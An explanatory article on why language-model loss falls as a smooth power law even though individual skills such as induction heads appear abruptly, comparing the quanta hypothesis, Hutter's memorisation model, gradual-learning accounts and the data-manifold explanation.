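# How many abruptly learned skills add up to smooth scaling curves

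## Smooth loss curves and sudden skills

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each piece of text that might come next in a passage. Training adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the pieces that actually came next. A model's average error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the model gets bigger, sees more data or trains for longer, but some of its individual abilities appear abruptly, within a short stretch of training or above a certain size. One proposed way to reconcile these observations is that the smooth curve is the sum of many small, sudden gains that happen at different times. Some theories in which learning is mostly gradual also predict much the same curve.

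### What the loss measures

The pieces of text are called tokens. Each token is a short string, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. A token's context is all the text the model is given when it predicts that token.

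The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, or 0.69 nats (the same quantity with natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10 bits. Certainty, if correct, costs nothing. A model that spread its bets evenly over 50,257 tokens would pay 15.6 bits every time. Researchers call this penalty cross-entropy, and the figure they normally report is its average over n tokens, each in its own context:

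L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

The same token can be nearly impossible to guess in one sentence and obvious in another, so each ℓ belongs to a token in a particular place. Each ℓ also has its own history over training, which the average discards.

No model can bring L to zero, because text is not fully predictable even in principle. The reducible loss is the part of L above the lowest value any model could reach.

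### Power laws and the three scaling axes

A power law is a relation y = C x^(−a). Doubling x always multiplies y by 2^(−a). Taking logarithms gives log y = log C − a log x, so on log-log axes the curve is a straight line with slope −a. For a loss with a floor, the usual form is L = L∞ + A x^(−a), and the line is straight only after you subtract L∞. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between regimes.

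A loss curve can plot loss against the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, or the number of training steps S, where a step is one update of the parameters on a batch of text. Each point represents a separate finished model in a plot against N or D, but the same model at a different stage of training in a plot against S.

The exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured are the classic example. Their models were small by present standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their fitted curves had no floor on the loss.

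| What grows | Exponent | Effect of a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | α_N ≈ 0.076 | multiplies the loss by 0.95 |
| Training tokens, D | α_D ≈ 0.095 | multiplies the loss by 0.94 |
| Training steps, S | α_S ≈ 0.76 | multiplies the excess from unfinished training by 0.59 |

The third exponent is ten times larger than the first, but it applies only to the gap between a model's current loss and the loss that the same model would reach with unlimited training. The first two apply to the whole loss, and they are so small that halving it would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about 1,500 times as much data, even if the laws held that far and the other resource never ran short.

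The average loss L can fall by 5% because the loss on every prediction falls by 5%, or because one prediction in twenty goes from an average loss to zero while the other nineteen stay unchanged. The curve of L is identical in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues recognized this danger and wrote that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared it to economic growth, a smooth aggregate that doesn't show which inventions produced it.

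### A skill that arrives in a narrow window

The best-studied sudden gain is the ability to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. Most modern language models are transformers, which are networks with a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and looked for one arrangement of heads.

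The mechanism takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each position. The second, the induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's probability. So after [A][B] … [A], the model predicts [B]. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appear together in the training data, so it is an algorithm rather than a stored table of common pairs.

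Olsson and colleagues measured how well models use earlier text by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a context with the loss on the 50th. A model that uses earlier text well should have a lower loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through the run.

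The change is visible in the model's predictions of single tokens. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

There is good evidence that the circuit causes the jump in small models. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, never made the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching, one-layer models did make it, and deeper models made it earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of the gain. For large models the evidence is correlational and comes from about 15 snapshots per run. There is also some doubt about how much the circuit explains beyond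 this measure, because Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute learning from worked examples in a prompt to a different set of heads.

This change left a visible bump in the average loss, the only place where the curve stopped being convex. Olsson and colleagues remark that most interesting behaviours, such as the emergence of arithmetic, "would be microscopic on the loss curve", so induction heads may be exceptional mainly in being easy to see. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a less conspicuous case involving grammar. Chen and colleagues found that syntax-tracking attention heads form during a sharp drop in loss, before scores on a grammar test improve.

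### Why learning can be abrupt

Training changes every parameter a little at a time, so sudden learning needs explaining. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) offer an explanation they call speculative. Each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, which is how much a small change in it would lower the loss. An induction head is little use without a previous-token head to supply something to match, and a previous-token head may be no use until a later head reads its output. Both gradients therefore start small, but not at zero, because a head that attends vaguely to all earlier tokens also picks up a bit of the previous one. As each head improves, improving the other lowers the loss more, so the gradients grow together. The simplest version has two parameters, u and v, and a loss of (1 − uv)²/2, so u changes at a rate of v(1 − uv) and v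 at a rate of u(1 − uv). If both start at 0.01, uv takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. If both start at 0.0001, uv takes 8.1 units to reach 0.1 and still only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Deep linear networks, which multiply whole layers of such parameters together, also show long plateaus and sharp transitions. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) credits this result to Saxe and colleagues.

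On this account, the network learns during the plateau even though the loss barely changes, and small experiments support this. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list (modulo 17). The loss plateaued and then fell quickly, a pattern they call abrupt learning. The share of attention on the right positions was already rising during the plateau, and it rose more gradually than the loss fell. The plateau disappeared when they gave the network the trained attention weights from the start, but giving it the trained layers after attention did not help.

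A sudden drop in the loss therefore doesn't imply that anything inside the network changed suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a more awkward case from Singh and colleagues. In a controlled setting, many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. Their contributions roughly added up, and the sharp transition appeared only in the total.

### Jumps in time and jumps in scale

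People use "emergence" for two kinds of jump. One happens during training, when a network lacks a skill at one checkpoint and has it shortly afterwards. The other appears between fully trained models of different sizes. The usual definition of an emergent ability, which *Emergence* (2025) quotes from Wei and colleagues (2022), describes the second kind, an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. An early example is arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models. Average loss improved predictably with size across the family, while success at arithmetic could change abruptly.

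Induction heads are a clear jump in time and, past a very low threshold, no jump in scale at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences per batch, B, and the number of tokens per sequence, T, and fitted a formula for when the heads form:

training tokens at formation ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × T^0.38

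With 1,024-token sequences, this gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 400 million for batches of 512. The formula omits model size because it made no significant difference. Predicted and observed points agreed closely (correlation 0.986) for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If you tested the finished models on repeated sequences, you would find the skill in all of them and have no reason to suspect that each had acquired it suddenly.

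A model needs only two layers to form induction heads. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a lump in their curve of loss against compute at the transition from one-layer to two-layer models, and they left the one-layer models out of their fits. Olsson and colleagues think it quite plausible that the lump appears because one-layer models lack induction heads.

Conversely, a skill might in principle separate large models from small ones even though every model that has it learned it slowly, because the small ones lack capacity. Some reported jumps may also come from all-or-nothing scoring of the test, though researchers still disagree about this. Sudden learning during training can explain a jump in ability between small and large models only if model size affects when, or whether, a model learns the skill.

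### A sum of small steps

In August 2022, before most of the supporting evidence existed, Nanda and Lieberum proposed a way to reconcile smooth loss with sudden skills. They conjectured that the loss curve of a large model is "the sum of many tiny phase changes". Each phase change is a reverse-S curve, in which the loss on some skill stays flat or improves slowly, drops fast, and levels off. They suggested that the sum looks smooth because a large model contains many circuits, which form at different points in training, but they labelled this explanation as speculation. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) similarly argue that averaging over all the data conceals most of the breakthroughs a model goes through.

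Ten thousand equal drops in loss, scattered over a training run, would look smooth on any plot because each would account for only a ten-thousandth of the total fall. But if they were evenly spaced, they would add up to a straight line on linear axes, not a power law. For a power law, the drops have to get rarer or smaller at a particular rate. Nanda and Lieberum suspected that scaling laws follow from the statistics of how circuits are distributed, but they didn't specify those statistics.

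Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the quanta hypothesis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. Under this hypothesis, a network's knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, which it has either learned or not, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies of use fall off as a power law, so does the reducible loss.

The hypothesis could be wrong in several ways. Models might not learn in steps at all. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists three places the power law could come from: the overall dynamics of training, such as the optimiser and its schedule; single-token losses that each fall as a power law; or tokens that the model learns at different times. Only the third fits the hypothesis, and loss curves for individual tokens can distinguish it from the second. The exponents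 for parameters, data and steps also have to be consistent with one another, because the hypothesis derives all three from one distribution of use frequencies. It may also be impossible to find quanta inside a trained network, in which case the word may only be a label for a drop in a curve. Gradual theories yield power laws too, so a good fit to the average loss is weak evidence, and better evidence would come from observations on which the two kinds of theory disagree. Even if training is a long run of small jumps, those jumps may not account for the abilities that large models have and small ones lack.

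## How discrete skills with power-law frequencies produce a power-law loss

The derivation assumes little about neural networks. It needs a list of things to learn, a rule for when the learner acquires each one, and a power law in how often each one matters. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) showed this for a learner that only memorises, two years before the quanta hypothesis.

### A learner that only memorises

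In Hutter's model, each training example consists of a feature, drawn at random from an infinite list, and its label. For example, the features could be words and the labels classes of words. The learner stores every pair it sees, so it labels a feature correctly only if it has seen that feature before. It learns each feature from a single example, and seeing one feature never helps with another.

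Let θᵢ be the probability of feature i. After D examples, the learner makes a mistake on the next one only if that example shows some feature i (probability θᵢ) that none of the earlier examples showed (probability (1 − θᵢ)^D). The expected error is the sum of these chances over all features:

E(D) = Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^D

Each term decays exponentially at its own rate, so the shape of the total depends on how the rates are distributed. With ten equally common features, E(D) is 0.9^D, which falls to 35% after 10 examples and 0.5% after 50, an exponential decline that no language model shows.

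Now let the frequencies follow a power law, with θᵢ proportional to i^(−(α+1)) for some α above zero. Features much more common than 1/D have almost certainly turned up by now, and features much rarer than 1/D almost certainly haven't. The boundary lies at the rank r where r^(−(α+1)) is about 1/D, so r grows as D^(1/(α+1)). The error is roughly the total probability of the features beyond r, which is proportional to r^(−α). Substituting for r gives

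E(D) ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

Hutter's more careful calculation gives the same exponent, and exponents fitted to synthetic data were close to the predicted values of 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.091 for α = 0.1.

The list of skills has to be infinite, or at least too long for the learner to finish. With plentiful data, the error of a model with a fixed number of quantities to estimate typically falls as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1), depending on how you measure it. Language models improve far more slowly, and Hutter conjectured that any explanation of such small exponents needs data of unbounded complexity. Hutter calls his own model "admittedly totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". It never generalises to a new input, and it doesn't include model size.

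### The three parts of the quanta hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues kept the list and the power law but replaced the memorised feature with a quantum. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, so it can help on text that the network has never seen. Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. Discreteness: good prediction requires an enumerable set of all-or-nothing quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which ones it has.
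2. A shared order: some quanta lower the loss more than others, which ranks them, and an optimally trained network learns them in that order. Scale only changes how far down the list a network gets.
3. Power-law use frequencies: the share of predictions that the k-th quantum helps falls as a power of k.

With a thousand quanta, there are 2^1000 possible combinations of learned and unlearned quanta, but if every network learns them in the same order, a network's state is described by the number it has learned, n.

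Real networks needn't learn quanta in exact order of frequency, as long as they tend to learn common quanta well before much rarer ones. Hutter's learner has no fixed order, since which of two rare features it meets first is a matter of chance, but the exponent is the same.

For simplicity, the basic derivation also assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene. The derivation further assumes that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that use it.

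### From use frequencies to the loss

Write p_k for the use frequency of the k-th quantum:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, and dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to one. The sum is finite only if α is above zero.

Let b be the average loss on predictions whose quantum the network lacks, and a the average loss once it has the quantum. A network with the first n quanta then has the loss

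L_n = a (p₁ + … + p_n) + b (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because all the frequencies add up to one, this rearranges to

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

So the floor L∞ is a, and the reducible loss is the gain per quantum times the share of predictions whose quantum is still missing. An integral approximates the remaining sum: k^(−(α+1)), integrated from n to infinity, is n^(−α)/α. Therefore

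L_n − L∞ ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

The reducible loss is a power law in the number of quanta learned. Its exponent is α rather than α + 1 because the loss is a sum over all the quanta not yet learned, and that sum shrinks more slowly than its individual terms.

### From quanta to parameters, data and training steps

Nobody can directly measure n, the number of quanta a network has learned, so the theory needs a way to estimate it from the model size, dataset or training run. Michaud and colleagues gave a rule for each.

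"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that every quantum takes up the same capacity, C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, so its reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α), and the parameter scaling exponent α_N equals α.

For data, they assumed a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A set of D examples contains about D p_k that use quantum k. The last quantum n to pass the threshold satisfies D p_n = τ, so n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Substituting this into n^(−α) gives α_D = α/(α+1), the same exponent as in Hutter's model. This exponent is smaller than α_N because each further quantum is rarer than the last. Learning ten times as many quanta takes ten times as many parameters but 10^(α+1) times as much data.

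For training steps, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, reasoning that rarely used quanta produce small gradients. They offered this more as a possibility than as a result. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T n^(α+1), so a run of S steps is long enough to learn (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta. This again gives α_S = α/(α+1).

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) filled in that reasoning in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. Each training step moves the parameters along the gradient averaged over all examples. Only the examples that need a given skill push the parameters consistently towards it, so progress per step is proportional to the skill's frequency, p, and to the strength of each example's push, s. If the parameters have to move a distance d before the skill works, the learning time is proportional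 to d/(s p), which is the skill's difficulty, d/s, divided by its frequency. This gives the 1/p_k rule if all quanta are equally difficult.

With α_N = α, the data exponent has to equal α_N/(1 + α_N), a prediction with no free constants that measured exponents can test.

### Why a higher threshold makes the curve less noisy

Hutter's model is the case τ = 1, where a single example is enough to learn a feature. A feature expected to appear once in D examples has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, so the boundary between learned and unlearned features is very blurred. If α = 0.4, the features that the learner has between a 95% and a 5% chance of knowing span a factor of about 18 in rank.

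With τ = 100, chance matters much less, because a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10. The same zone of doubt then spans a factor of only 1.3 in rank. Networks trained on two datasets of the same size will learn nearly the same quanta, and their losses will differ less. Michaud and colleagues therefore point to a threshold well above one as an improvement on Hutter's model. This comparison is between networks that have learned equally many quanta, which takes 100 times as much data with a threshold of 100 as with a threshold of one.

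Another source of noise in Hutter's single-run curves is that the model scores one prediction at a time, as either right or wrong. Using a large test set or averaging over the run removes this noise.

### A worked example

If α = 0.4 and every missing quantum adds one bit of loss to the predictions that need it, the reducible loss is about 0.805 × n^(−0.4) bits, since ζ(1.4) is about 3.11. The last column assumes a threshold of 100 examples.

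| Quanta learned | Reducible loss, in bits | Loss removed by the latest quantum, relative to what remains | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 4% | 7,800 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 196,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.04% | 4.9 million |

Each row has ten times as many quanta as the one above, which requires ten times the parameters but about 25 (10^1.4) times the data. The reducible loss falls by 60% from one row to the next. Halving the reducible loss takes 5.7 times as many quanta and 11 times as much data.

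The percentages in the third column follow a simple rule. Learning quantum n lowers the loss by (b − a) p_n, and the reducible loss at that point is (b − a) n^(−α)/(α ζ(α+1)). Dividing the first by the second leaves

relative step ≈ α/n

Learning the hundredth quantum improves the predictions that use it by a full bit, but only about one in 2,000 predictions use it, so learning it removes 0.4% of the reducible loss.

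On log-log axes, the steps also get closer together. The hundredth quantum comes at a horizontal-axis value 1% higher than the ninety-ninth and lowers the curve by 0.4%. For the thousandth, the figures are 0.1% and 0.04%. The staircase has an average slope of −0.4 everywhere, and after the first few dozen steps it looks like a straight line.

If the exponent is near 0.076, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured for parameters, even the first quantum would remove only about 8% of the reducible loss. A visible bump, like the one from induction heads, would have to come from one of the first few quanta or from several that the network learned together.

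### When parameters and data are both limited

Each exponent above applies when only one resource is scarce. In the original theory, parameters and data limit the number of quanta separately, so n is the smaller of N/C and (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that this is too rigid, because in practice a larger network learns more from the same data.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, replaced the hard minimum with a smooth one. They set 1/n equal to A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)), where U is the number of unique training tokens and A and B are fitted constants, which gives

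L(N, U) = L∞ + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Under this formula, extra data lowers a small model's loss only a little, because the model has no room for more quanta, and lowers a large model's loss more. The widely used Chinchilla law instead adds separate terms for parameters and data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size.

Xu and colleagues trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, repeating the data as many times as was helpful. Extra data helped larger models more, as the quanta formula implies. The formula's typical error over the 20 combinations of model size and data size was 0.013 nats with four fitted constants, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla law with five. Adding a fifth constant to the quanta formula, to control how sharply the loss shifts from one limit to the other, reduced the error to 0.008.

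This is good evidence that parameters and data limit the same quantity, but weaker evidence that the quantity comes in discrete units, because the formula doesn't require n to be a whole number. The models were also small and reused scarce data, which is where an additive law should do worst.

### Unequal gains and unequal costs

Not every quantum will lower the loss by the same amount. In their appendix, Michaud and colleagues worked through two alternatives in which a network that lacks a quantum predicts the token using only its overall frequency. The loss on that token is then −log p_k, which is larger for rarer quanta.

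If learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor, the gain is the same for every quantum and the loss again follows an exact power law. If learning it makes the prediction certain, rarer quanta bring larger gains, and the reducible loss picks up a second term proportional to n^(−α) log n. Michaud and colleagues call this correction small, which is true for very large n, but it fades slowly. With α = 0.4, the local slope of the curve is about 0.27 at 100 quanta and 0.32 at 10,000. The curve would look straight over any short stretch, but an estimate of α from its slope would be too low.

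The loss depends on the product of each skill's use frequency and its gain. If the gain grew as k^γ, the reducible loss would fall as n^(−(α−γ)). So you can't infer the use frequencies from a measured exponent unless you also know how the gains vary.

Costs can vary too. Minniti and colleagues let the k-th quantum take up parameters in proportion to k^δ and require examples in proportion to k^ε. The exponents become

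α_N = α/(1 + δ) and α_D = α/(1 + α + ε)

Both curves remain power laws, but their exponents no longer have a fixed relation. If all quanta need the same number of parameters and have the same threshold, α_D must be smaller than α_N. If these requirements vary, α_D is smaller only when δ is less than α + ε. For α = 0.08 and a constant threshold, α_D exceeds α_N if the thousandth quantum takes up just twice as many parameters as the first. A dataset in which α_D exceeds α_N would therefore count against equal requirements, but it wouldn't show that learning is continuous.

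### Skills that depend on one another

The theory also treats quanta as independent of each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this leaves largely unexplored how skills build on one another, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more sensible.

Minniti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has to compute x^8. Even if every example requires x^8, the network may learn squaring first, because it can then compute x^8 by squaring three times. In their version of the formula for learning time, difficulty depends on what the network already knows, so frequency alone no longer determines the order in which it learns skills.

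Dependencies between skills don't necessarily disrupt the scaling law. If every use of a specialised skill also uses the general skill it depends on, the general skill is at least as common, so a ranking by frequency already puts it first. The scaling law could break down if some common skills were hard to learn before several rarer ones, since they would be learned much later than their rank implies.

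### Frequencies that are not a power law

The power-law loss depends mostly on the third part of the hypothesis, that the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. If there were m equally common quanta instead, loss would fall linearly as parameters grew, until the network had room for all of them. As data grew, loss would barely change until the typical quantum reached its threshold, then drop sharply. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes similar behavior in an artificial task with many layers of equally common rules, where the error follows a single S-shaped curve as the training set grows.

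If use frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the loss falls exponentially with the number of quanta, and so with parameters. But it still falls as a power law in data. The first quantum below the threshold has a frequency of about τ/D, and the frequencies in the rest of the tail sum to a fixed multiple of that, so the loss falls as 1/D. Hutter found the same exponent of 1 for a broad range of rapidly falling frequencies. A power law in data therefore doesn't prove that use frequencies follow a power law. The small observed exponents are more informative, because within this model they require a long tail of rare skills.

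The argument extends beyond machines. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives exponential curves for uniform environments and power laws for environments with many rare situations. It also applies the idea to Wright's observation that the labour needed per aircraft falls by a fixed fraction each time total output doubles.

### Quanta that a network can never learn

An architecture may be unable to carry out some computations at all. Suppose a network can never learn every M-th quantum. The share of predictions that it loses for good is the sum of p_M, p_(2M), p_(3M) and so on. A factor of M^(−(α+1)) comes out of every term, and what remains adds up to one, so the floor on the loss rises by

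(b − a) M^(−(α+1))

In the worked example, missing every tenth quantum raises the floor by 0.04 bits, and missing every second one raises it by 0.38 bits. The learnable quanta beyond rank n still make up a constant share, 1 − 1/M, of the old tail, so the reducible loss above the new floor remains proportional to n^(−α).

Michaud briefly explored unlearnable quanta in 2026, and Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Olmo Hybrid*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running state along the text. The model can express some computations that a transformer can't, and it reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens than a comparable transformer. They wanted to know why an advantage on a few formal problems should help with ordinary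 text.

In their version of the theory, every quantum has the same chance of being hard for the architecture to express, whatever its rank. The network may miss such a quantum entirely, learn it only in part, or need more parameters and examples to learn it. In all three cases, the exponents stay at α and α/(α+1). Only the multipliers change, along with the loss floor if the network never gets the full gain. A more expressive network uses less capacity on hard-to-express quanta, so it has more left for others that both architectures could learn.

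Merrill and colleagues compared this with fitted curves for the two architectures. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. With the exponents held equal, the multiplier on the data term was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the loss floors did not clearly differ. These results most closely match the case in which the transformer can learn the awkward quanta but needs more examples of each. However, a recurrent variant that theory suggests is less expressive scaled about as well, so the hybrid's advantage may have another source.

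Both results depend on the missing quanta being spread evenly through the ranking. If they are, α is a property of the text, and different architectures trained on the same text should have the same exponents. If an architecture mostly failed on rare skills, the tail would have a different shape and the exponent could change.

### Where the power law in use frequencies might come from

Both Hutter and Michaud et al. assumed the power law in frequencies rather than deriving it. The power law in the loss follows from that assumption. The obvious precedent is Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank.

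Word counts can't settle the question, however. Frequencies proportional to one over the rank correspond to α = 0, where the frequencies of an infinite list add up to infinity and the formula for the exponent doesn't apply. Hutter tested the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. The learning curve was close to a power law at first but later fell faster because the vocabulary ran out. Words also don't match quanta one to one, since one skill may serve thousands of different words, while a single word may require different skills in different sentences.

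Minniti and colleagues propose that the power law comes from the way skills build on one another. They describe a hierarchy with a few general skills at the top, such as recognising a noun phrase, and many specialised ones further down, such as finding an off-by-one error in a loop. Lower levels contain more skills, but each skill is rarer.

Suppose that every skill branches into r more specialised ones, and that the use frequency of a skill falls by a factor of q from one level to the next. At depth d there are about r^d skills, so a skill there has a rank k of roughly r^d and a frequency proportional to q^(−d). Eliminating d gives

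p_k ∝ k^(−(log q / log r))

so that α + 1 = log q / log r. If each skill branches into two and frequency falls by a factor of 2.64 per level, α is 0.4. Two branches then account for 2/2.64, or 76%, of their parent's uses, and in the other 24% the text needs nothing more specialised. A smaller α means that more of the uses continue downwards. For α = 0.08 with two branches, the share is 95%.

Skill frequencies follow a power law if the logarithm of frequency falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of skills, so neither quantity has to change exponentially with depth. For example, if the number of skills down to depth d grows as d^u and their frequency falls as d^(−v), then α + 1 = v/u.

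This argument helps explain the power law, but it still assumes that the two rates keep the same ratio over the whole range. It doesn't explain why natural language should have that property, or why α should be small. Minniti and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial tasks that they had built to be hierarchical, and they point out that a scaling curve alone can't establish the mechanism.

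The proposal also conflicts with the original derivation's simplification that each prediction depends on only one quantum. If specialised skills build on general ones, a prediction that uses a specialised skill also depends on the general ones. To recover the n^(−α) law, Minniti and colleagues have to assume separately that the loss is proportional to the summed use frequencies of the missing quanta.

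## How gradual learning produces the same curve

Many components that each improve gradually can add up to a power law, just as many small, abrupt steps can. The simplest gradual model has the same exponents as the quanta hypothesis.

### The same exponent without steps

Suppose the thing to be learned splits into independent components, and component k contributes p_k to the loss before training, with p_k proportional to k^(−(α+1)) as before. This time nothing is all-or-nothing. Training shrinks whatever is left of each component's error at a rate proportional to p_k, so common components improve quickly and rare ones slowly. After training time t, the loss is

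L(t) = Σ p_k e^(−p_k t)

By the same reasoning as for Hutter's learner, the loss is roughly the total weight of the components that training has barely changed, which here are those with p_k below about 1/t. Therefore

L(t) ∝ t^(−α/(α+1))

This is the exponent that the quanta hypothesis gives for training steps. If we replace the sum with an integral, the gradual loss for α = 0.4 is 0.90 times the loss of a learner that masters each component k all at once at t = 1/p_k. The curves coincide if that learner instead masters each component at t = 0.69/p_k, when the gradual learner has removed half of that component's error.

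Gradual learning also gives the same exponent for parameters. A model with room for only the first N components keeps the error from all the others, however long it trains, and that error is proportional to N^(−α). Gradual learning therefore implies the same relation, α_S = α_N/(1 + α_N). If real models fit this relation, that would be evidence for power-law frequencies, but not for learning in steps.

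Hutter's formula is nearly the same sum, because (1 − θ)^D is close to e^(−θD) when θ is small. In that model each feature is learned all at once, and the exponential is approximately the probability that it hasn't been learned yet. Averaging over the random timing of these sudden events therefore gives nearly the same expression as gradual decay.

The decay doesn't have to be exponential either. Any function of p_k t that falls from one to zero gives the same exponent, provided it falls faster than t^(−α/(α+1)). If it falls more slowly, the error left on common components outweighs the error on rare components that training hasn't reached, and the total has the same slope as a single component. Several of the theories below depend on which case applies.

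*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* describes three mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape and concludes that an observed learning curve doesn't reveal the learner's internal structure.

Psychologists long described how people speed up with practice as a power law, but Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) recount in *Refining the Law of Practice* that this was an artefact of averaging over people whose individual curves are closer to exponential. Heathcote and colleagues analysed 475 people in 24 experiments and found that an exponential fitted better than a power law in over 80% of individual cases, according to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the sense of balance. In that study's own forgetting data, the power law's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the difference was negligible when a single curve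 was fitted to everyone's data. Individual curves may also have breaks. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, fitted 25,280 curves from four cognitive tasks and found that several power-law pieces joined together described them better than one. Performance usually dipped briefly at a join and then rose above its earlier level.

### Fitting a smooth function more finely

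In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed an explanation that doesn't divide the task into components. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space. But photographs of one cup, taken from every angle and in every light, differ in only a few independent ways, so they lie on a curved sheet within that space. Such a sheet is called a data manifold, and its dimension d is the number of independent ways the data vary. On this account, a network approximates a smooth function on the manifold, and a larger network approximates it more finely.

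The exponent follows from geometry. If a network with N parameters can divide the manifold into about N patches, each patch is about N^(−1/d) across. Within a patch the network fits a flat piece, and the curvature that it misses causes an error proportional to the square of the patch's width. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, and so as the fourth power of the width:

L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−4/d)

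Halving the width of the patches cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the manifold. A small exponent therefore means a high dimension. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for parameters would need a manifold of about 53 dimensions. The argument doesn't require a power law in the data or any difference between common and rare skills.

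*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. With D training examples, the nearest one to a new input is typically about D^(−1/d) away, so the data exponent is also about 4/d. In the basic form of the quanta hypothesis, by contrast, the data exponent has to be smaller than the parameter exponent.

Bahri and colleagues call this the resolution-limited regime, and they distinguish it from a variance-limited regime, in which one resource is fixed and the other is already plentiful. In the variance-limited regime, the remaining error is mostly random, and more data or more width averages it away, so the loss approaches its limit as 1/D or 1/width, whatever the data look like. You can therefore learn very little about the task from an exponent of 1. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 in this regime across a range of image datasets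 and architectures.

The prediction of 4/d is most accurate when researchers control the dimension. Bahri and colleagues took artificial inputs with a chosen number of dimensions, had a teacher network label them, and trained student networks to imitate the teacher. The students' exponents for both model size and data closely matched 4/d. On standard image datasets, where they had to estimate the dimension, they found the relation "less clear". Sharma and Kaplan also tested the theory on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the dimension Sharma and Kaplan estimated for some small datasets predicted the exponent for model size.

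Another of Bahri and colleagues' experiments fits the manifold account well. They merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones, which changed what the network had to predict but not the images. The exponent for data didn't visibly change, though it changed a lot when they added noise to the images. The first result is somewhat hard to explain if the exponent comes from the skills a task requires, unless most of those skills concern the images and not the labels.

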